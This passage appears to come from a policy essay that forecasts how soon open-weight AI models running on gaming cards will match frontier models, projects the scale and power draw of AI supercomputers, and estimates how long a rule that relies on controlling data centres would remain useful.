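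Measured lags suggest an earlier date than Osman's. In Epoch AI's analysis of May 2026, open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models on average. If GLM 5.2 was that far behind when Osman spoke in mid-2026, closed models first reached its level in about February 2026. A model running on a gaming card would match that level 6 to 12 months later, by February 2027 at the latest. Osman is probably right to call his forecast conservative, at least as measured by benchmark scores.

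However, benchmarks may overstate the small models' abilities. Osman reports that the 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.6 beat a 397-billion-weight model from the same family that was only two or three months older. Under the densing law, such a reduction would take almost 14 months. The newer model's documentation supports some of the gains in coding, but the larger model still scores higher in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

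Memory could be a problem here, as it was for Moravec, who assumed it would keep pace with speed. A model with 27 billion weights leaves about 18 gigabytes on the card for conversations, while GLM 5.2 supports conversations of up to a million tokens. Somebody also has to pay to train the small model and give the weights away. Osman recognises this and argues that businesses will have to fund open models, but he can't promise they will.

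He didn't name a test. He says his earlier prediction that a model running on one workstation card would match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came true within months, but he gave no benchmark for that either. A fair check would use private questions and long coding tasks chosen before the small model came out. If no downloadable model that fits on the card has matched GLM 5.2 on both by January 2028, the forecast was wrong.

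Pilz and colleagues projected that if trends in AI supercomputers continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost about $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. That is about 30 times the power of Colossus, or growth by a factor of 1.9 a year. The Next Web cites an International Energy Agency projection that all the world's data centres would use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by the end of 2026, an average of 114 gigawatts. The 2030 machine would draw about 8 per cent of that.

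The trend has held so far, and Amazon's campus in Indiana is already larger than the machine forecast for June 2026. The forecast's weak point is funding, because it requires budgets to almost double every year. The Human Brain Project also relied on promised money and received only about 60 per cent of it. If the trend continues, the leading machine should draw about 1.8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, so a much lower figure would be an early sign of a slowdown.

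The forecast could also get the total right but the location wrong. Pilz and colleagues thought that a power shortage at a single site might lead companies to split training between several. Forecasts that volunteers or small firms will train frontier models over the internet are even less reliable, because they extend a growth rate that started from very small runs.

### How long a rule would last

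Suppose a government wants to control a dangerous capability by regulating large data centres, on the assumption that the capability exists nowhere else. A company releases the first model that has it on 1 January 2027, and keeps the weights secret. The assumption then holds until:

release date + lag = date when others can run an equally capable model

The latest estimate of the lag is about three months for open-weight models of any size, and the range for a model that runs on one gaming card is 6 to 12 months. Halving and doubling these figures is a mild test because it covers only a fourfold range. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for open-weight models of any size, 5 to 22 months, covered a wider one.

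| Lag | Open-weight model of any size | Gaming card, short lag | Gaming card, long lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | mid-February 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| As measured (3, 6 and 12 months) | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Doubled | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

The relevant column depends on whom the government is worried about. A criminal group with money could buy a server to run some of the larger open-weight models, so the assumption fails for that group in April 2027. For a person with a gaming computer, it fails between July 2027 and January 2028.

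The government also needs time to act:

useful life of the rule = lag − time to put the rule into force

If the rule takes effect six months after the release, the measured lags for a gaming card leave it zero to six months of useful life. Doubling the lags gives it 6 to 18 months, and halving them means it takes effect too late or on the day the assumption fails. Six months is fast for a legislature. Illinois will begin its audits about a year and a half after the governor signed the law. A rule already in force when the model is released is useful for the full lag, and advance notice from the developer could add some of the months before release.

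The lag for a particular skill may differ from the average. Open-weight models have been further behind in cybersecurity than overall, so a rule about hacking might last longer than the table suggests. The gaming-card figures date from August 2025 and may also be too short.

A policymaker could allow for this by scheduling the first review for when half the shortest measured lag for a gaming card has passed, which in this example is 1 April 2027. Before that date, officials could test the best downloadable models on a gaming card and a small server, using private tasks that measure the dangerous capability itself. If one of those models passes, the government can no longer rely on controlling data centres alone, whatever the average lag is.
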